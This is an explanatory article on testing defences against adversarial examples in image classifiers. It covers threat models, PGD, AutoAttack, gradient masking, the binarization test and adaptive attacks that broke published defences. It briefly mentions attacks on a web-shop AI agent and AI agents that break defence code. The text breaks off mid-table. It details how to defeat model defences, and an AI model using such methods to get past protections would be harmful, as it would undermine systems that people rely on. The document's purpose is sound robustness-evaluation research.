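# Testing Adversarial Defences Fairly: Several Attack Types and a Full Comparison of Clean and Attacked Predictions

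## What a defence test measures and how it can mislead

An adversarial defence is a change to a machine-learning system meant to keep its answers correct when someone alters the input to cause errors. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign one label from a fixed list to an input such as an image, an email or a program file. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, to make a model answer wrongly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports demonstrations on spam filters as early as 2004 and on deep image-recognition networks from 2013. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a well-known picture in which a faint pattern laid over a photograph of a panda makes a network label it a gibbon.

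Tiny changes to an image can fool a model because their effects add up across many pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* for a model that multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If every number shifts by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. The rise grows with n even though each shift stays small, and even a small 32 by 32 colour image holds 3,072 numbers. For a full network, they chose the direction of each shift using the gradient, which gives the direction of change in each pixel that increases the model's error. One network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

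A test of a defence compares a defended model with a standard model, which is built for the same task but lacks the defence. The tester attacks both and counts their mistakes. Many published tests have given wrong results.

### What the attacker may do

A defence can only work against particular kinds of attacker, so a test starts with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one there may be no experiment that could disprove the defence's claims. Some attackers will accept any wrong label, but a malware author needs a malicious program to pass as harmless and gains nothing from the opposite mistake.

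Changes to an image are usually limited by a norm, a single number that measures the size of the whole change. For example, an image might have four pixels with values 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If an attacker changes them to 0.23, 0.46, 0.70 and 0.90, the perturbation is (+0.03, −0.04, 0, 0).

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel: 0.04.
- The L2 norm is straight-line distance: √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
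- The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes: 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation norm that the threat model allows. In a four-pixel image, an L∞ budget of 0.04 lets the attacker shift every pixel by 0.04, a change with an L2 norm of 0.08. An L2 budget of 0.05 rules that out but allows a change of 0.05 to a single pixel, which exceeds the L∞ limit. A budget therefore means little without its norm. For CIFAR-10, a widely used set of 32-by-32-pixel images, the common choice is L∞ with ε = 8/255, which allows each colour value to change by up to eight of the 255 steps in which image files store brightness.

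Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats poorly. They defend the limits by arguing that a model that fails under a small norm budget will almost certainly fail under a more realistic threat too. A study described by NIST supports the concession. The researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring rather than by optimisation.

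Tests also differ in how much the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can at most send inputs and read the answers. This restriction may hinder the attacker only modestly, since NIST reports that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Grey-box access covers everything in between. A test can mislead if the attacker knows every parameter of the underlying model but nothing about the defence around it. Carlini and colleagues argue that a test should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, just as cryptographers assume an attacker knows how a cipher works. An attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack.

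### What the common defences do

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples while the model is learning and trains it to label them correctly. In Goodfellow and colleagues' digit experiment, it cut the error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. It usually reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs somewhat and takes a lot of computing time.

Input purification leaves the model unchanged and cleans the input before the model receives it. The cleaning can be as crude as JPEG compression. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a diffusion purifier, which adds random noise to drown out the attacker's pattern, then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise.

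Detectors are meant to recognise altered inputs so that the system can reject them. One detector used for comparison in *MixDefense* (2021) looks for inconsistency among the model's own predictions. A rejection is neither a right nor a wrong label, so the tester has to state how they count rejections of both clean and attacked inputs.

### Three figures and what they leave out

Let f be the model, N the number of test inputs, x an input, y its true label and x′ the version that the attack returns. Then:

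clean accuracy = (number of inputs with f(x) = y) ÷ N

robust accuracy = (number with f(x) = y and f(x′) = y) ÷ N

attack success rate = (number with f(x) = y and f(x′) ≠ y) ÷ (number with f(x) = y)

Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 inputs correctly before an attack and 45 after it. Its clean accuracy is 90%, its robust accuracy is 45%, and the attack success rate is 50%, because the attack turned half of the correct answers into wrong ones. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) instead divides all wrong answers after the attack by all inputs, which gives a success rate of 55%. The first definition makes a defence that lowers clean accuracy look better than it is. If a defended model labels 50 inputs correctly before the attack and 45 after it, the success rate is only 10%, but robust accuracy is still 45%.

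*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget produces an error. This is a stricter standard than withstanding one attack. Nobody can search every perturbation of a 3,072-number image, so in practice testers count an input as robust when the attacks they try fail on it. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper bound on the true value for those test inputs. Adding another attack can lower it but never raise it, provided the attack keeps to the budget and the original label is still correct for the altered image.

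In statistics, an estimator is unbiased if its average over repeated samples equals the true value. Robust accuracy measured with attacks doesn't meet this definition, because missed adversarial examples can only make it too high. Using ten times as many test images would reduce the random error but not this overestimate. For a defence test, "unbiased" therefore has its everyday meaning, that the procedure doesn't favour the defence.

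The choice of attack and the way the tester summarises the results commonly bias a defence test. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of the literature on robustness testing, identifies similar problems. It finds published evidence against assuming that a fixed set of attacks represents safety, or that average results are close to worst-case results.

### A failed attack has two explanations

When an attack fails on an input, either the model has no adversarial example within the budget around that input, or it has one that the attack was too weak to find. The score is the same in both cases.

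Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, show how much a model's measured robustness can depend on the attack used. They tested a CIFAR-10 model with twenty outputs for ten labels, so that every label has a spare. The model is trained to classify adversarial examples as the spare of their true label, and a final step converts spares back into labels. An ordinary attack lowers the score of the true label, but the model then chooses the spare and the system still gives the right answer. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, two long-established attacks left robust accuracy at 73.03% and 62.71%, and AutoAttack, the standard package, left it at 58.61%. Yu and colleagues then designed an attack that lowers the scores of the true label and its spare together, which left the same model with 29.52%.

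The overestimate also tends to affect only the defended model. Existing attacks work well on undefended models. Salvatore and colleagues report one with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and an upper bound of zero can't be an overestimate. If the same attacks then fail because of something unusual in the defended model, the resulting overestimate is counted as a benefit of the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) gives a clear example, a defence that blends each input with other images before classifying it. The standard model, already hardened by adversarial training, scored 42.5% under attack. Adding the defence raised the score by 20.9 points, to 63.4%, against an attack that ignored the blending, but by only 1.4 points, to 43.9%, against an attack that included it.

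Not every defence collapses like this. Lin and colleagues tested purifiers in front of an AI agent that picks products on web-shop pages. When the attacker knew about the defence, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression and from 87.5% to 57.5% with a diffusion purifier. The diffusion purifier kept a good part of its advantage, although the sample was only 60 pages and the accuracies against the informed attacker are upper bounds too.

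A badly set up attack can make a defence look stronger than it is, even when the tester knows how the defence works. The defence in *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) includes a detector, and the adaptive attack against it has a setting for how much effort goes into evading that detector. Robust accuracy was 39.6% with the setting at 0 and 27.2% at 0.1, but it rose to 34.7% at 1 because the attack then put too little effort into causing errors. A tester who tried only 0 and 1 would have reported a figure at least 7.5 points too high. Results also depend on the software used. Cinà and colleagues score attacks by how close they come to the best known result, and the same attack scored 90.9% in one code library and 26% in another.

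Whether a prediction is right or wrong has no useful gradient, so attacks maximise a smooth substitute, the loss that the model minimises in training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that the mismatch between this loss and actual classification errors makes common attacks overstate robustness.

Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, reported that over half of the defence papers at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had delivered significantly less than they claimed. He compared such defences to changing a cipher so that it shifts each letter by 14 places instead of 13, which defeats the old decoding method but makes the cipher no safer. His advice grew into the 2019 guidance by Carlini and colleagues. Much of today's common practice comes from that guidance, including stating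 a threat model, attacking the defence adaptively, reporting clean accuracy, checking that attacks get stronger when the budget grows, and publishing the code. They warned readers not to follow the checklist mindlessly, since a useless defence could satisfy all of it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, judge that even robustness to small norm-bounded changes remains largely unsolved and that many defence evaluations still lack rigour.

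### Averages can rise while inputs get worse

Now suppose that the attacks are as strong as anyone could wish. The summary can still mislead. Here are two models on five test inputs:

| Input | Standard, clean | Standard, attacked | Defended, clean | Defended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | right | right | right | wrong |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | right |
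| 4 | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| Share right | 60% | 40% | 80% | 60% |

The defence raises clean and robust accuracy by 20 points each and lowers the attack success rate from one in three to one in four, so it is an improvement on balance. But the defended model fails under attack on inputs 1 and 2, the only inputs on which the standard model withstood the attack. It gets input 1 wrong even without an attack.

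The averages hide this because each shows only a net change. One more robust input out of five could mean one gain and no losses, but here it means three gains and two losses. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the lost inputs are, and an attacker who can choose which inputs to attack will care far more about the losses than the average. If inputs 1 and 2 were the only malicious programs in a malware test, the defence would have made it easier for malware to evade detection, which it was meant to prevent.

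No established protocol compares both attacks and models input by input. The 2019 guidance recommends comparing attacks this way and counting the defence as having failed on an input if any attack succeeds, but the result is still one average per model. Comparing two models on the same inputs comes from separate work on model updates, where researchers call an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip.

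## Choosing attacks that differ and checking that each one works

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and only a successful attack can lower it. An attack that searches in nearly the same way as an earlier one will mostly fail on the same inputs, so testers use several attack families. Attacks in the same family search for errors or change inputs in the same way. The families differ in what the attacker needs and in what makes the attack fail.

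| Attack family | What the attacker needs | How the attack works | What commonly defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient | Gradients | Makes one large change in the direction that raises the loss | A loss that curves, so that the starting direction soon becomes wrong |
| Iterated gradient | Gradients | Makes many small changes and recalculates the direction each time | Zero, random or misleading gradients |
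| Minimum-norm | Gradients, in most cases | Looks for the smallest change that causes an error | The same gradient problems, and randomness in the model |
| Score-based random search | The model's score for every label | Tries random changes and keeps those that help | Too few queries |
| Label-only | The model's final label | Starts from a wrongly classified image and moves it towards the original | Too few queries, since each answer reveals little |
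| Transfer | A similar model | Attacks the similar model and reuses the altered inputs | A substitute that isn't similar enough |
| Outside the norm limits | A way to make the change, such as cropping | Searches over crops, patches, rotations and so on | Training on the same kind of change |

Minimum-norm attacks have the practical advantage that a single run gives robust accuracy at every budget. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes the attack by Carlini and Wagner (2017) as maximising L(x′, y) − λ × ‖x′ − x‖, the model's loss minus a penalty for the size of the change. The attack searches for the λ that gives the smallest successful change. If the smallest changes found on four images have norms of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.09, robust accuracy is 50% at a budget of 0.04 and 25% at 0.06.

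Score-based and label-only attacks simulate an attacker who can't see inside the model. A tester with full access should still run them, because some defences ruin the gradients without removing the adversarial examples.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) cites earlier findings that adversarial examples are more likely to transfer between two models when their loss gradients point in similar directions. A tester often has a good substitute model available, because many defences add a component to an existing model. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, lists one that added a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation. That defence scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% once testers also tried adversarial examples made on the model it was built from.

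Attacks outside the norm limits matter because real attackers ignore those limits. The phishing pages in the NIST report, for example, were cropped and blurred. Even switching from one norm to another can change how defences rank. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models by robustness across a range of budgets. The model that came first for L∞, the norm used in its training, ranked in the bottom half for L0 (the number of changed pixels), L1 and L2.

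### Projected gradient descent

Most gradient attacks in current use are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD tries to raise the model's loss, usually the cross-entropy loss. This equals −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the true label. With an L∞ budget of ε, the steps are:

1. Start at the original image, or at a random image within the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current image.
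3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, set it to the nearest allowed value. Keep every pixel between 0 and 1 as well.
5. Go back to step 2 until the model gives a wrong label or the attack runs out of steps.

In symbols, each round computes xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α × sign(∇L(xᵢ, y))), where Proj stands for the correction in step 4.

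The four-pixel image used earlier was (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90). With ε = 0.04 and α = 0.03, if the signs of the gradient are (+, −, +, +), the first round gives (0.23, 0.47, 0.73, 0.93). If the signs at this new point are (+, −, −, +), the second round gives (0.26, 0.44, 0.70, 0.96), which step 4 corrects to (0.24, 0.46, 0.70, 0.94). The third pixel is back at its original value because the sign of its gradient changed after the first round. A one-step attack would have left that pixel at 0.74.

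PGD can fail even on a model with good gradients. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute this partly to the fixed step size. The result depends heavily on the value chosen, and the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so running many steps doesn't guarantee a strong attack. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set points, first after 22% of its steps. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the highest loss hasn't improved since. After each halving, it restarts from the image with the highest loss so far. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models.

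The loss can also make an attack fail. A classifier computes its probabilities from raw scores, or logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change which label scores highest, so the model's decisions stay the same. But the probability of a confident correct answer gets so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, and the gradient of the loss becomes exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with nearly this problem, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

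They proposed another loss that ignores the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(true label's logit − highest other logit) ÷ (highest logit − third-highest logit)

With logits of 5, 3 and 1 and the first label correct, DLR is −(5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = −0.5. With logits of 500, 300 and 100, it is still −0.5. DLR is positive only when the model misclassifies the input.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

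Croce and Hein combined two versions of APGD with two existing attacks and fixed all the settings in advance, so that users can't weaken the test by choosing bad ones. AutoAttack consists of:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss and 100 steps. They kept this loss because it is widely used and gave the best results on defences that involve randomness.
- APGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, which aims in turn at each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores. On colour-image datasets, aiming at particular labels worked better than accepting any error in 35 of 36 comparisons.
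- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, again aimed at nine labels. It uses the gradients of the logits instead of the gradient of a loss, and can work on models where the loss gradient is useless.
- Square Attack, a score-based random search that makes 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

An input counts as robust only if all four of AutoAttack's attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein wanted the attacks to differ because one can fail badly on a model where another works well, and even attacks with similar scores can succeed on different inputs. They ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. For the exception, the difference was 0.03 points, and the original test had used an attack that needed far more computation.

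The following figures from their CIFAR-10 tests show robust accuracy under each part, in per cent, at an L∞ budget of about 8/255:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Neural level sets | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Restricted hidden space | 89.16 | 8.16 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 33.91 | 0.28 |
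| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The three gradient attacks give similar scores for adversarial training but not for the other defences. Neural level sets, the model with the vanishing gradients, appears almost fully robust under the cross-entropy loss but loses half its accuracy under DLR. FAB fails on every input with k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that sets all but the largest values in each layer to zero, while the gradient-free Square Attack does best against it. APGD with DLR was the most dependable across all the models, and its score was never more than 12 points above that of the best attack. The largest gaps were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy.

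The third row shows that very different attacks can give similar results that are both far too high. The paper that proposed restricting the hidden space, the network's internal representation of an image, reported a robust accuracy of 32.32% under PGD. Checking this with a completely different kind of attack, such as Square, would have given 33.91%. The two figures are within two points of each other, but both are more than 30 points too high.

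Despite such cases, testers often trim the package. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB because it posed no threat to the models under test, cut the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40 and used a quarter of the test images. These cuts are reasonable for comparing similar models under identical settings. But FAB was the strongest single attack on two of the five defences above, so a tester can't know in advance that it is unnecessary for a new defence. Running the full package on a small sample first would show whether any part is redundant.

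### Building an ensemble automatically

When attacks are chosen by hand, another combination might do better with the same amount of computation. Scionis and colleagues used an algorithm to choose from a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks, some in several versions. For each image, they found the smallest successful change made by any attack in the pool. They then scored attacks and combinations by how close they came to these smallest changes.

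The algorithm starts with an empty set of attacks. At each step, it gives more queries to whichever attack improves the result most per extra query. A query is one forward or backward pass through the model. The algorithm stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries in total, or earlier if nothing improves the result. An attack that soon stops finding smaller changes therefore gets few queries. One long-established method received only 100 or 200 in some of the final sets.

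Scionis and colleagues built the sets on 17 models and tested them on 13 others. Under L2, the 12,000-query set did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13, and robust accuracy was 1.5 points lower on average. For one ImageNet model, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new set. Under L∞, the norm that most defences and attacks focus on, AutoAttack was slightly stronger. The new set matched or beat it on only 5 of the 13 models, and robust accuracy was 0.2 points higher on average.

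These results suggest that for well-studied models under L∞, adding more varied attacks of the same general kind now gains very little. They also show where AutoAttack misses adversarial examples, especially under other norms. But every attack in the pool uses gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't faithfully test defences that obscure gradients.

### Gradient masking

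Gradient masking is a property of a model that makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. The attack is like a hiker in fog who tries to reach a summit by always walking uphill. If the ground is flat or covered in small bumps, the hiker can't find the summit by following the slope.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can cause this:

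- An operation such as rounding has no useful gradient, or numerical errors spoil it.
- Random changes to the input or the network make each calculated gradient differ from the last.
- A very long chain of calculations makes the gradient shrink to nothing or grow out of control.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially. Adversarial training, one of the two without masked gradients, kept an accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10.

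Attack results can reveal masking when they break certain expectations. An iterated attack should do better than a one-step attack, and an attacker with full access to the model should do better than one without it. Random sampling shouldn't find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. A larger budget should make attacks more successful, and with an unlimited budget they should always succeed. For instance, at an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no model can do better than guessing. Athalye and colleagues caution that masking doesn't always break these expectations.

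Testers can often work around the problem. Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for steps without a useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel before classification. The attack runs the image through the real defence, including the rounding, to get the model's prediction, but calculates the gradient as if rounding returned its input unchanged. The resulting direction is slightly wrong but usually good enough, although the attack may need more iterations. If the defence is random, testers usually average the gradient over many runs.

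Masking also explains why many near-identical attacks add little to a test. A one-step attack, PGD with 7 steps and PGD with 20 steps all follow the same gradient, so a useless gradient stops all three. In a results table, their failures look like three separate confirmations that the defence works.

The tests of Sabre, a defence that cleans images before classification, had this flaw among others. The Sabre paper, published at IEEE S&P, a top security conference, reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the previous best defence. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) pointed out that the tests used several nearly identical attacks but no gradient-free, label-only or adaptive attack. The Sabre paper's own results also showed clear signs of masking, since accuracy on a set of speech recordings rose from 83.57%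 without an attack to 91.21% under a one-step attack and 95.68% under PGD with 20 steps.

The cause was a mistake in the test code, which applied BPDA to Sabre's cleaning step even though that step already had a usable gradient. This replaced a good gradient with a poor one. After Carlini removed the line responsible, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. Sabre's developers then released three revised versions, and he broke each of them with another one-line change. One version contained a rounding function whose gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere. In the last version, following the gradient raised accuracy to 100%, so he moved in the opposite direction, which reduced it to 4%.

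### Testing the attack on a planted example

Signs like these catch only some weak attacks. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a more direct check, which they call the binarization test. They modify the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists near each test image, then see whether the attack finds one. For each image, the tester does the following:

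1. Create many random variations of the image that lie well inside the perturbation budget, and at least one that lies exactly at its limit.
2. Run them through the defended network up to its last layer and record the values that would enter that layer.
3. Train a new last layer with only two labels, one for the variations inside the budget and one for those at the limit. It must separate the two groups perfectly. If it can't, skip the image.
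4. Run the original attack on this new model, starting from the unaltered image, which belongs to the inside group. Every variation at the limit is now an adversarial example.
5. Try random changes as well, about as many as the number of queries the attack made.

The attack's score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They leave the rest of the network unchanged, so anything in it that masks gradients will still do so. They also scale the new layer's outputs to match the original range of logits, because a change of scale could by itself make the attack easier or harder.

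The random changes in step 5 show how hard the test is. If they succeed nearly as often as the attack, passing the test is not evidence that the attack works. Testers can make the planted examples harder to find by moving the boundary between the two labels closer to them. The recommended procedure is to start with the hardest version and make it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. If it never does, it fails the test.

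Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original attacks on thirteen published defences, and it would have flagged eleven of those attacks. Other researchers had already broken eleven of the defences. For one of the two still unbroken, the original attack scored 0.04, meaning it missed the planted example 96% of the time. The code had left part of the network in training mode, so the model's behaviour changed during the attack. Fixing this and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 gave the attack a perfect score and cut the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

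The test can also compare attacks on the same defence. For the defence that restricts the hidden space, robust accuracy was 32.32% under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under AutoPGD and 0.71% under FAB. As Zimmermann and colleagues made the planted examples harder to find, PGD and AutoPGD scored lower, but FAB still found one every time. The test therefore identified the best of the three attacks without using their results on the real defence.

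A defence with a detector needs two versions of the test, because an attack has to both change the label and avoid detection. In the normal version, the planted examples are ones that the detector misses. An attack that ignores the detector might pass this version by luck, so the inverted version plants examples that the detector catches and requires the attack to find them. On the other previously unbroken defence, the original attack scored only 0.26 and 0.63. An attack that accounted for the detector scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

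A sound evaluation must pass the test, but passing doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound. Two flawed evaluations passed. One used a working attack incorrectly, pushing each image away from the model's predicted label instead of its true label, so the attack sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't detect this error because its two-label model makes no mistakes before the attack. The other evaluation passed because the test was too easy, with random changes succeeding more than 75% of the time.

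Because all thirteen evaluations were faulty, the figure of eleven out of thirteen measures how often the test catches a bad evaluation, not how often it accepts a good one. The improved attacks that broke these defences give some evidence about the latter. Of these, nine passed the test and four failed. A failing score therefore shows that an attack can be improved, even if it has already done serious damage.

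Pintor and colleagues (2021) took a more passive approach with what they called indicators of attack failure. Zimmermann and colleagues describe these as measurements taken during a gradient attack that reveal faults such as vanishing gradients. The indicators can point to the cause of a failure, which a binarization score doesn't, but the binarization test also works for attacks that don't use gradients.

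### Adapting the attack to the defence

Even a varied set of working attacks can't replace an attack designed for the particular defence. The broadest evidence comes from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, which examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, chosen to cover a range of ideas. Almost all of their developers had tried adaptive attacks, yet all thirteen defences proved substantially weaker than claimed. For most, accuracy under attack fell to the level of the undefended baseline. A common mistake was to reuse, unchanged, an adaptive attack that had broken an older defence.

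The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only known techniques. The effort went into understanding each defence. Many complicated defences depended on one or two components, and attacking those was enough. Where possible, the attacks computed gradients through the whole defence. Where gradients didn't help, a score-based or label-only attack sometimes worked better.

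The most important choice was the loss. Some of the original attacks maximised a quantity that could rise without bringing the model any closer to an error. Unlike gradient masking, this fault would defeat even a perfect search. A similar fault explains why the defence with a spare output for each label did so well under AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues point out that all of AutoAttack's component attacks share a goal that can be met through the spare output without causing an error. Their own attack surpassed AutoAttack's final result within three steps.

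*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) shows how to adapt attacks to a defence in practice. This defence makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of the network, and combines them with an operation called CrossMax. It looked encouraging because it scored well under AutoAttack and because strong attacks on it produced changes that resembled the target label, such as cat-like shapes for "cat", as they do on many robust models.

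The original attack found the planted example in only 60% of cases on the binarization test, so Zhang and colleagues built a stronger one. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy changed as follows:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Also replacing CrossMax with a simple average while making the adversarial examples | 32.6% |
| Also averaging gradients over the defence's randomness | 27.5% |
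| Also using more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

The largest drops in robust accuracy came from replacing CrossMax, which had masked the gradients, and from the final round of adjustments. Robust accuracy was 13.8% under a separately developed attack based on APGD, and 10.9% when an image counted as broken if either attack succeeded. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels, the same approach reduced robust accuracy from 47.9% to 13.6%. The tests used only 100 images, but sampling error can't explain differences this large.

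Bugs in an adaptive attack can make a defence look weaker than it is. In the first version of their report, Zhang and colleagues ran an attack in several stages and measured each change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so some changes were ten times larger than the budget allowed. One of the defence's developers found the mistake. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original images and the unmodified defence. Any tester can add this check with little effort.

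It is an open question whether software could take over this work. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) ran an early test of this with AI agents that read a defence's code and try to break it. The strongest agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 taken from real research code. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 of the exercises and 11 of the research defences. These results are for models from early 2025 and are weak evidence of what later models can do.

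RobustBench lists both a defence's score under AutoAttack and the lowest score that any known attack has achieved. On its CIFAR-10 leaderboard for L∞ attacks at 8/255, whose newest entries date from 2024, the two scores are identical or differ by a few hundredths of a point for most entries. Most of these are adversarially trained networks without unusual components. AutoAttack seems to measure them well, although for some of them nobody may have tried very hard to find a stronger attack. The large differences occur in defences with unusual components. For example, the score of K-Winners-Take-All falls from 18.50% to 7.40% with a longer run of Square Attack.

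MeanSparse shows that a small difference in measured robust accuracy can change whether a defence appears to help. It adds an operation to an already trained model that removes small variations in the model's internal features. The best model on the leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. With MeanSparse added, the same model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, an apparent gain of 1.57 points that would have put it in first place. An adaptive attack that used BPDA to get past the new operation reduced this to 73.10%, which is 0.61 points below the model without MeanSparse. Another model followed the same pattern, scoring 71.07% without MeanSparse, 72.08% with it under AutoAttack, and 68.94% with it under the adaptive attack. These results remove the evidence that the operation helps, but they don't prove that it does harm, because the scores without MeanSparse come from AutoAttack alone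 and are upper bounds too.

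## Combining the results of several attacks

A tester who runs several attacks gets a table with a row for each input and a column for each attack. Each cell shows whether the model still gave the right label. The tester needs a rule to reduce this table to a single score, and the choice of rule can determine which of two defences looks better.

### Four scoring rules

Suppose there are N inputs and m attacks. Let r(i, j) be 1 if the model labels input i correctly both before and after attack j, and 0 otherwise. The robust accuracy under attack j alone is R(j) = (1/N) × Σᵢ r(i, j). The tester can then use:

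- the mean over attacks, (1/m) × Σⱼ R(j)
- the strongest single attack, minⱼ R(j)
- the per-example worst case, (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ r(i, j), which counts an input only if every attack fails on it, as AutoAttack does
- a pooled test set, (1/N) × Σᵢ r(i, a(i)), where a(i) is the one attack that the tester draws at random for input i

For any model and any set of attacks, per-example worst case ≤ strongest single attack ≤ mean over attacks. The first inequality holds because minⱼ r(i, j) is at most r(i, k) for every input i and every attack k. Averaging over the inputs shows that the worst case is at most R(k) for every k, including the attack with the lowest accuracy. The second inequality holds because the smallest of several numbers can't exceed their average. The worst case equals the strongest single attack only when that attack breaks every input that any of the others breaks.

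If the tester draws one attack for each input, choosing attack j with probability w(j), the pooled score is on average the weighted mean Σⱼ w(j) × R(j), where R(j) is the score under attack j alone. With equal probabilities, it estimates the plain mean. The pooled score can never fall below the per-example worst case, but it can by chance fall below the score under the strongest single attack. With 1,000 inputs, the standard deviation due to the draw is at most 1.6 percentage points. Pooling saves computing time because each input needs only one attack. A tester who has time to run all the attacks on every input can calculate the weighted mean exactly.

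A tester tries two defences, A and B, on ten inputs with three attacks: noise, rotation and cropping. Both defences label all ten inputs correctly before the attacks. The tester expects mostly cropping, so the pooled test draws cropping with a probability of 80%, and noise and rotation with 10% each.

| Input | Attacks that break A | Attacks that break B | Attack drawn for the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
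| 1 | noise, cropping | noise | cropping |
| 2 | rotation, cropping | noise | cropping |
| 3 | cropping | noise | noise |
| 4 | cropping | noise, rotation | cropping |
| 5 | cropping | rotation | cropping |
| 6 | cropping | rotation | cropping |
| 7 | none | rotation, cropping | cropping |
| 8 | none | cropping | rotation |
| 9 | none | cropping | cropping |
| 10 | none | cropping | cropping |

Defence A withstands noise on nine inputs, rotation on nine and cropping on four. Defence B withstands each attack on six. The scores are:

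| Rule | A | B | Better defence |
|---|---|---|---|
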